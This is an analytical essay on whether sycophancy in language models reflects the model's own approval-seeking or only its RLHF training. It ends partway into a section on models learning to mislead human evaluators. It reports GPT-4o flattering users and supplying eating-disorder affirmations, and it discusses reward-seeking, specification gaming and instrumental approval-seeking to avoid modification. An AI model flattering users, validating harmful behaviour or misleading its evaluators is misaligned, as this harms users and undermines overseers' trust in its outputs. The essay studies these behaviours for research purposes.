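# Is approval-seeking a goal of the sycophantic model or of the training that shaped it?

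## What is sycophancy, and what might be seeking approval?

Sycophancy, in research on artificial intelligence, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, defer to them or praise them more than the facts warrant. It occurs in systems that developers have tuned on human ratings, and most researchers attribute it to that tuning, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and the tuning therefore makes such answers more common. This explanation doesn't settle what is seeking approval. The finished chatbot might itself pursue its users' approval, or only the training procedure might have pursued it, leaving a chatbot that habitually agrees but has nothing inside that tracks whether anyone approves.

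In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one poster complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. More worryingly, when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, including one about the "clean burn of hunger". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the episode based on Bloomberg's reporting. On Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model.

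OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made things worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

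OpenAI launched the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. The A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their metrics, so they shared a bias with the model they were checking.

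The longer post says the updated model "aimed to please the user". It also explains that in training, OpenAI rates the model's responses and changes the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. This explanation doesn't attribute any aim to the model. Both descriptions could be true of GPT-4o, but the second doesn't imply the first.

### How training on human approval works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher on a measure learned from human preferences. In outline, it has four steps.

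1. Pretraining. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result can continue almost any kind of document, flattery and blunt criticism included. Developers usually then train it further on examples of good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant.
2. Human comparisons. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
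3. The reward model. Developers train a second network on those comparisons, so that it can give any new answer a numerical score. It stands in for the human raters, who could never read everything that the training produces.
4. Weight updates. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights (the numbers that fix its behavior) so that high-scoring answers become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

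Approval comes in at the second step. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers use preferences where no single right answer exists, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. But raters also judge answers to questions that do have a right answer, and a rater with a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The reward model can learn this bias from the comparisons, and the weight updates can then pass it on to the language model. How much each stage contributes is unclear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and notes that it often fails to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimization algorithm.

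None of this machinery runs when the finished model answers a user. When someone typed a question into ChatGPT on April 26, 2025, the model used fixed weights to compute probabilities for the next word, then the next, and no reward was part of that computation. A thumbs-up afterward could become data for a later round of training, but it had no effect on the model that had written the answer. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* points out that even during training, the standard procedure never gives the reward to the model. The model acts, the training loop computes a score, and the algorithm uses the score to change the weights.

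The model may still seek approval. Changes to its weights might give it an ability to predict what people will like and a disposition to choose answers accordingly. But the way RLHF works rules out a chatbot that collects approval the way a worker collects wages.

### What the word covers

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two kinds of sycophancy in one reply. A user writes that he believes 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that he is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is 5.

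Giving the wrong number is factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. A model that can't subtract would also answer 5, so researchers first ask the question neutrally and keep only the items the model gets right. The compliment is sycophantic praise, and it would be just as unearned if it came with the correct answer.

Matters of opinion need a different test because there is no correct answer to check a reply against. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) counts a reply as opinion sycophancy when a model that had been neutral endorses the user's view as its own. Another form is social validation, in which the chatbot affirms a user's feelings, conduct or self-image whether or not they merit it. Most of what alarmed people about the GPT-4o update was this sort of praise and validation.

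Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover all of this. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the model responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a checkable error. Only one covered a model quietly lowering its standards or showing deference in a way that flatters the user's abilities.

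The same researchers asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors. Over 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and nearly 89 percent agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is its main cause. They agreed much less on what counts as sycophancy. The group's average rating was very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.18. Benchmark rankings also differ. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures social validation in advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic.

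Evidence from models' internal activity also supports treating sycophancy as several behaviors rather than one. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between examples that showed a behavior and examples that did not, then added that difference to the model's activity while it was answering. In Qwen3-30B, adding the difference for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers. The larger of the side effects on praise and on justified agreement averaged about 1 point.

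In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three hypothesized modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the text distinguished the modes with 57.8 percent accuracy, while the model's internal representations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. I would not infer motives from the separation in either paper, because a blind habit and a plan to please could each have its own internal direction.

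The word "sycophancy" ordinarily implies a motive, since a sycophant flatters to gain something. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the standard tests don't measure any such motive. They suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that look only at outputs. Ye and colleagues find that recent research has largely set motives aside and treats sycophancy as a pattern in models' outputs.

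Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy in a similar way in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. Under their definition, the user must give a cue, the answer must shift toward it, and the shift must reduce what they call epistemic integrity, for example by weakening the answer's grounding in fact or leaving out a correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, and neither does a change of mind in response to good evidence. A definition like this lets researchers count cases of sycophancy without first settling what causes them, so a high count is not evidence that a model wants approval.

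### Two candidates, and four accounts of the model

"Seeking approval" can describe either the training process, which scores answers and changes the model's weights, or the policy, which is the trained model considered as a rule that turns a prompt into a distribution over possible answers. For GPT-4o, the claim about training is almost a matter of record, since OpenAI added a score based on users' clicks. Showing that the policy seeks approval requires separate evidence, because very different policies could have received the same clicks.

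At least four accounts of the policy would explain why it agrees with the user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5.

The simplest possible mechanism is an agreement heuristic. During training, answers that agreed with claims introduced by phrases like "I believe" tended to score well, and the weights changed until such phrases made agreement more likely. In this case, the model does not represent whether the user is pleased.

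*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes a different account of factual sycophancy. Language models routinely revise their answers using information in the prompt, such as a missing fact from the user or a newer figure from a search tool, and they would be much less useful if they didn't. On this view, the policy treats the user's "5" as evidence and gives it more weight than a bare assertion deserves. The user matters as a source of information, and a false claim in a textbook could lead to the same error.

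A user-approval seeker, by contrast, chooses "5" because it expects that answer to please the user. If it expected him to welcome a correction, it would correct him. This is close to an early description in AI safety writing, where Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2021 of sycophants as people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" (quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026).

The remaining possibility is a reward-seeker, which represents its grader and chooses answers according to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the answer, whether a person, a reward model or an automatic test. A reward-seeker that believed an automatic test was marking the arithmetic would answer 6, even though this would disappoint the user. When the user is also the grader, as with thumbs-up clicks, it may be impossible to tell from the answers whether a policy seeks the user's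 approval or the grader's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and stresses that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, in which case it is not a reward-seeker.

Researchers often classify sycophancy as specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. This classification does not show which of the accounts is correct, because a policy can game a specification whether or not a high score is its goal.

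A single model may also fit more than one account. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders on longer tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. Two accounts could also apply within one reply. The model might repeat the user's "5" because it gives his answer too much weight as evidence, but that hardly explains why it calls him brilliant, because he offered no evidence on that point.

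The public record on GPT-4o consists of flattering outputs and a description of the reward signals behind them. Those outputs could come from a habit of praise or from a policy that predicts what each user wants to hear. To tell these apart, researchers need situations in which the two would produce different answers, and OpenAI's posts don't describe such a test.

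## What would count as having approval as a goal?

GPT-4o's flattery does not show whether approval was its goal, partly because people use the word "goal" for different things. Some ascribe a goal to a system whenever doing so helps them predict it. Others also require that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, or that something inside it represents the goal. People using different standards can therefore disagree about whether a chatbot has approval as a goal, and about whether the goal belongs to the chatbot or to its training.

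### Goals that help to predict

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers how a chess player might predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could work from the physics of the circuits or from the program, but neither is practical against a good chess computer. The player does better to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then look for the most rational move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. A system has goals in this sense if people can explain and predict its behavior by ascribing goals to it, whether or not it "really" has desires.

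RLHF meets this standard easily. Someone who knows that the raters like praise can predict that training will make the model more flattering, without computing any weight updates. It is less clear that the policy meets it. GPT-4o's users could have predicted that it would call their plans brilliant by assuming that it wanted to please them, or equally well by assuming that it praised every plan. Assuming an approval goal is only useful if it predicts something that the simpler rule doesn't.

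Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point about a thermostat in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one mechanism explains everything it does, though one could also say that it tries to keep the room close to 68. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single physiological mechanism accounts for all of those behaviors and no others, so "it wants food" captures something a description of the mechanisms would miss.

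A heuristic of agreeing with the user is like the thermostat. A policy would be more like the animal if it agreed with one user but argued with another who enjoyed arguing.

To judge what goals a model has, we also have to judge what it believes. A chatbot that annoys a user by contradicting her may not seek approval, or it may seek approval and have misjudged what would please her. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can reasonably guess that animals are driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A model that only converses also takes no separate actions that we could compare with its words. A good test of approval-seeking therefore has to control what the model believes about its audience.

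*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a more skeptical view, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because every behavioral test builds in assumptions about what goals and agents are. Dennett thought that we describe objective patterns in people's behavior when we attribute beliefs and desires to them. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict human behavior from physics alone, and holds that they would still miss real patterns if they didn't see people as having beliefs and desires. Studying sycophancy doesn't require settling much of this dispute, because whether a model starts to correct people who like correction is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about whether to call the result a goal.

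### Would it act differently if approval worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions had different effects. This excludes things that suit a purpose only by accident, such as a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns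 of the change and switches to the left is an agent whose goal is cheese, while a mouse that always chooses right is not, even though both did equally well before the change.

The same test works with approval in place of cheese. Suppose a developer hires raters who dislike flattery and prefer corrections, then repeats the training. The new reward model will learn their preferences, and the weight updates will produce a blunter chatbot. Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent because it adapts in this way. They say the trained policy generally isn't one, because its weights no longer change. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only when its design process is included. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one.

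I think it is premature to conclude, on this reading, that a language model's goal belongs to its training, because a model with frozen weights still reads its prompt. If the prompt describes what a user likes, the answers may change to match. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed that their actions have new consequences, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to inform humans. People inform chatbots the same way.

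Whether the chatbot has then "adapted" depends on how we model it. It has adapted if we treat the prompt as information about the environment and the policy as whatever the model does after reading it, but not if we treat the policy as one fixed rule that takes the whole prompt as input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the earlier definition on these grounds. That definition requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and essentially the same causal system can contain an agent under one labeling and no agent under another.

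The choice of variables also affects which goal the method identifies. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if an analysis leaves out the real objective, the method will label the variables that directly affect that objective as objectives themselves. An analysis that included users' reactions but left out the ratings that depend on them could therefore identify approval as the final goal of a system that was actually pursuing ratings.

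### How much does the goal explain?

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), formalizes Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it predicts behavior. To calculate it for a single decision, one first picks an outcome and a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. One then models an agent that pursues this utility with some level of competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. The probability that this agent chooses option d in situation s is proportional to

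exp(β × expected utility of d in s).

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. MEG uses the value of β that best predicts the real system, and measures how much better the prediction is than a uniform guess among the n options:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(d given s) − log(1/n)].

A mouse that can see the cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes toward it scores 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

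Suppose a chatbot can either agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and the outcome is the user's approval. If every user likes agreement, a policy that always agrees gets the highest possible score, 0.69, and so does a policy that works out what each user likes. If half the users instead prefer correction and say so in the prompt, the policy that follows each user's taste still scores 0.69. The policy that always agrees now pleases exactly half the users, so the approval hypothesis predicts its answers no better than chance. Its score falls to 0, the lowest possible, even though only the users have changed.

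MacDermott and colleagues list this kind of dependence on the situation among the limitations of MEG. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behavior observed so far. In a small gridworld, they also extended the target from one square to three, and the best policy's MEG score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because more policies would do well without aiming for it. For the same reason, pleasing users who like almost any friendly reply is weak evidence that a model has approval as a goal.

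When applied to chatbots, MEG gives a policy that reliably displeases its users the same score as one that reliably pleases them, since neither result is likely to be an accident. With a rich enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy is also maximally directed at its own output, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal very little. The outcome has to be something outside the text, such as how users react.

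The measure could also apply to training, with weight updates as the decisions and the reward model's score as the outcome. If the updates reliably raised the score and random changes to the weights rarely would, the updates would count as strongly directed at it.

### Does something inside represent approval?

A stricter standard requires an internal representation of the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for looking beyond behavior. A system may have a goal but be unable to reach it, and a system with a different goal may behave as its developers hope because this is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioral tests with probes, which are classifiers used to look for information in a model's internal activity. The definition of a reward-seeker already includes this requirement, since it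 has to represent its grader.

RLHF represents approval in at least one sense, because the reward model stores an estimate of what raters prefer and its scores drive the weight updates. But the chatbot's users may have quite different preferences from the raters.

For the policy to have approval as a goal, its predictions about what users will approve of have to influence its answers. A model trained on millions of novels and forum threads can presumably predict that people like compliments, but it could do so without using that prediction when it answers. Researchers could test this by altering the internal state that seems to encode the user's expected reaction, then checking whether the answer changes. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that such methods depend on how one interprets the internal states. A state that becomes active before agreeable answers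 might encode a prediction that the user will be pleased, or it might just be part of the mechanism that produces agreement. To find out which, researchers would need to test the model with users who don't like being agreed with.

### Ends, means and search

A policy may pursue approval for its own sake (a terminal goal) or as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). Højmark and colleagues make this distinction for reward-seekers. An instrumental reward-seeker might pursue the grader's approval to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Their definition of a reward-seeker covers both kinds, since both follow the grader's preferences while the grader is watching. Instrumental approval-seeking can also be harmless. For example, a model might be tactful because an offended user would stop listening to its advice.

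A model's ordinary behavior may not show whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the distant one. So if a model can keep its weights unchanged only by pleasing its raters, its behavior will look at least as directed at pleasing them as at keeping its weights unchanged.

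To test whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, an experimenter can break the link between approval and that goal. Kenton and colleagues note that a decision-maker stops responding to changes in an instrumental variable alone once an intervention cuts that variable off from the objective it serves. For example, an experimenter could convince the model that the developer will discard all ratings from a certain conversation. A model that flattered users to keep training from changing its weights would then have no reason to continue, whereas one that wanted the user's approval for its own sake would keep flattering. The test works only if the model believes the experimenter.

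A model can have either kind of goal without searching at answering time, that is, without generating several candidate answers, predicting how the user will react to each and picking the most pleasing. Training could instead produce a network that goes straight from signs of a user's taste to an answer that suits it. Some definitions of goal-directedness include planning, but Kenton and colleagues deliberately require only that the system would act differently if the consequences were different. Approval could therefore be a goal even if the model's written reasoning shows no deliberation about it. A model that does search may be searching for something other than approval, as when it tries several solutions to a math problem and keeps the one it can verify.

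### What the four accounts predict

These standards suggest several things to vary in an experiment. Shapira and colleagues point out that the user is both a source of claims and the audience for the answer. Accounts based on approval concern the user as audience, while the in-context updating account concerns the user as source. The table starts with a model agreeing with a user's false claim and gives each account's prediction when one thing changes.

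| Account | The user will not see the answer | The model believes its audience likes corrections | A textbook makes the claim, not the user | A new way to win approval becomes available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement heuristic | No change | No change, unless training turned such preferences into a cue | Less agreement, if the cue was the user's "I believe" | Ignores it |
| In-context updating | No change | No change, unless the preference suggests that the claim is unreliable | More agreement, if the textbook seems more reliable than the user | Ignores it, unless it bears on the facts |
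| User-approval seeker | Less agreement | Corrects the claim | Agrees only if it expects the user to like that | Uses it |
| Reward-seeker | No change, if the same grader scores the answer | Corrects the claim, if that audience is the grader or the grader rewards pleasing it | Agrees only if it expects the grader to reward that | Uses it, if it expects the grader to reward it |

The conditions in the cells matter because a sufficiently elaborate heuristic can imitate any of the other accounts on familiar inputs. If the training data contained many users who asked for criticism and then rewarded it, the model could have learned to criticize whenever someone asks. The last column is useful because there is no reason to expect a habit to extend to a way of pleasing people that training never reinforced, whereas a policy with approval as its goal should use it as soon as it understands that it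 would work. Bennett's hungry animal would likewise take up a new way of seeking food.

The nearest evidence on new means of winning approval concerns reward models instead of users. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. *Diff Mining* looks for words that become more probable after such training. On Spanish text these included color words, which matches a supposed preference for colors in Spanish answers that the researchers had held out for testing. This shift in word probabilities can't establish whether the model was applying its beliefs about graders in new ways or the training had simply strengthened an association between Spanish and colors, because one would expect the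 same shift in either case.

### A user who values being corrected

Suppose a user writes that she values being corrected when she is wrong and believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally. An agreement heuristic triggered by "I believe" would still produce "Sydney". In-context updating would mostly do the same, because her attitude to criticism is not evidence about Australia, although the model might take it as a sign that she is unsure and give her claim less weight. A user-approval seeker that took her at her word would answer "Canberra". So would a reward-seeker that expected an automatic test to mark the answer, but it would have said "Canberra" even if she had asked only for agreement.

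The answer "Canberra" proves little by itself, because an honest model would give it too. A comparison is more informative. Suppose the model endorses 60 percent of her false claims when she says nothing about correction, and 10 percent when she says she values it. If the rate drops because she now seems unsure, it should drop just as much when she will never see the answers. If it drops because the model wants to please her, the difference should disappear when she can't see them.

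Even a drop that depends on her seeing the answers could have an explanation other than approval-seeking, because developers train chatbots to respect what users ask for, and a correction she never reads wouldn't help her. Ruling this out requires a case where what she asks for differs from what pleases her. For example, she could ask to be corrected while the prompt includes a record showing that she has given a thumbs-down to every correction she ever received. A model that respects her request would still tell her that the capital is Canberra, while one that seeks her approval would say Sydney if it believed the record.

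## Does the training process aim at approval?

Developers specify what the training process maximizes, so its aim is easier to examine than a chatbot's goals, which have to be inferred from experiments. In RLHF, the process maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. It therefore aims at approval only to the extent that the score tracks approval, and the evidence on how closely it does is mixed.

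### What RLHF maximizes

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, let π(y | x) be the same probability for the policy in training, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r over π's answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favor answers that the starting model rarely gave. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

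The ideal solution has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and then renormalizes. To see that nothing does better, one can use π\* to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The second part is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

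Suppose the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time with the user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and otherwise corrects him. Suppose also that agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction and that β is 0.25. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 1.85, which is a probability of about 65 percent.

The penalty keeps agreement from reaching 100 percent. If a correction earns 0, the starting model's objective is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The objective rises to about 0.21 at 65 percent agreement, then falls back to about 0.10 at 100 percent, where the average reward is 0.50 but the penalty is 0.40. With β at 0.125 instead, the optimum would be 93 percent agreement. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. With the original β, a model that agreed only 1 percent of the time would end up at 7 percent,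 and one that never agreed would stay at zero.

This calculation doesn't require the model to represent anyone's approval. Best-of-N sampling makes this especially clear because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer draws N answers from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and shows the user only the top one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user sees agreement whenever at least one of the N answers agrees. For N = 5, that happens 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, of the time, which is close to the rate in the RLHF example.

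RLHF changes the weights, but the formula gives only the probability of each answer, not how the network arrives at it. It also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses one set of weights for all of them. Either a habit of agreeing with "I believe" statements or a prediction of what the user would like to hear could produce the 65 percent.

For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can't settle the question. If the starting model chose uniformly at random, the ideal RLHF policy would be exactly the hypothetical agent used in that measure, with reward as its utility and 1/β as its competence. The policy would then count as directed at reward by construction, regardless of its internal workings.

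### How a preference among raters becomes more agreement

The extra 0.5 in the example has to come from somewhere. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, traces it to the human comparisons. Developers usually fit the reward model on the assumption that

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It can also convert a preference into a reward gap, because the gap equals the log odds of the preference. A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer about 62 percent of the time. So in the example, a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to raise the model's rate of agreement from 20 to 65 percent.

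When there are many possible answers, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can directly create a gap in average reward between the two kinds. The paper averages the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over these mixed pairs, and calls the result the bias statistic. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreement earns more reward on average if and only if this statistic is positive. Otherwise, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the fitting error.

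Because the statistic averages log odds, it can give a different result from a simple count of votes. Suppose there is one correction and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer that one only 2 percent of the time. On average, they choose agreement 54 percent of the time. But the average log odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

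The paper proves that optimizing the reward makes the policy more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, so a model that is already confident in the right answer barely changes.

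To measure how common these reward gaps are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

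The percentages also mean that these reward models favored correction on most of the prompts. Whether a training run makes a model more sycophantic depends on which prompts it contains and how large the reward gaps are. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, neither of which holds in practice.

It is also unclear why raters sometimes prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers two possible reasons. A rater might know that the user is wrong but like an answer that seems supportive. Or the rater might share the user's misconception, in which case the model learns to agree with false claims even though nobody wanted flattery. The paper conjectures, but doesn't test, that training produces more sycophancy when users rate answers to their own prompts, as with thumbs-up clicks, because the rater then always shares the user's beliefs.

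### Do raters actually favor agreement?

The best-known early evidence that human raters favor answers that agree with the user comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). They studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs, and a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

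Sharma and colleagues then optimized answers against the preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of their three kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during reinforcement learning: giving warmer feedback on texts the user likes, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

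In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections were along the lines of "that doesn't seem right to me", and a preference model may reasonably give a lower score to an answer with no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

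A much larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), casts doubt on the idea that raters generally reward flattery. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The study covered three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website that compares chatbots) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

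| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Overall, the gaps were small and often largest where the user was right. A large exception was the +23.4 percent for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators partly explain the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they personally like, while Community Alignment may lead annotators to think more explicitly about values.

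The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both found a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues held other features of the answers constant, whereas the Meta study compared raw rates but separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. That separation matters because a rater who picks "yes, that's right" in response to a true statement hasn't shown a preference for flattery.

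A small gap in the data can still have a large effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. If a reward model learned exactly those odds as its reward for agreement, and everything else was as in the earlier example, agreement would rise from 20 percent to about 51 percent. With the odds from Community Alignment, it would rise to only 27 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since the value of β is invented and most of the pairs don't set agreement with a false claim against a correction. The Meta study didn't train a model on any of the three datasets, so it didn't measure how much sycophancy they would produce.

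Even appropriate approval could teach a model to be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement with them, while the model learns to associate agreement in general with reward. An agreement heuristic could plausibly arise this way even if no rater likes being flattered.

The pretraining text for newer models includes a great deal of chatbot output, and a model that learns to imitate chatbots may learn to imitate their sycophancy. It might then be about as agreeable as the reward model favors before its own RLHF starts. Comparing it before and after RLHF would show little change, even though RLHF on some earlier chatbot was the original cause. Claude 2 is probably too old for such imitation to explain much of the sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues saw at the start of reinforcement learning,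 but it may partly explain the sycophancy of a model from 2026.

### Training that misleads people

Two studies from 2024 examined whether training on approval makes models mislead people, not just agree with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

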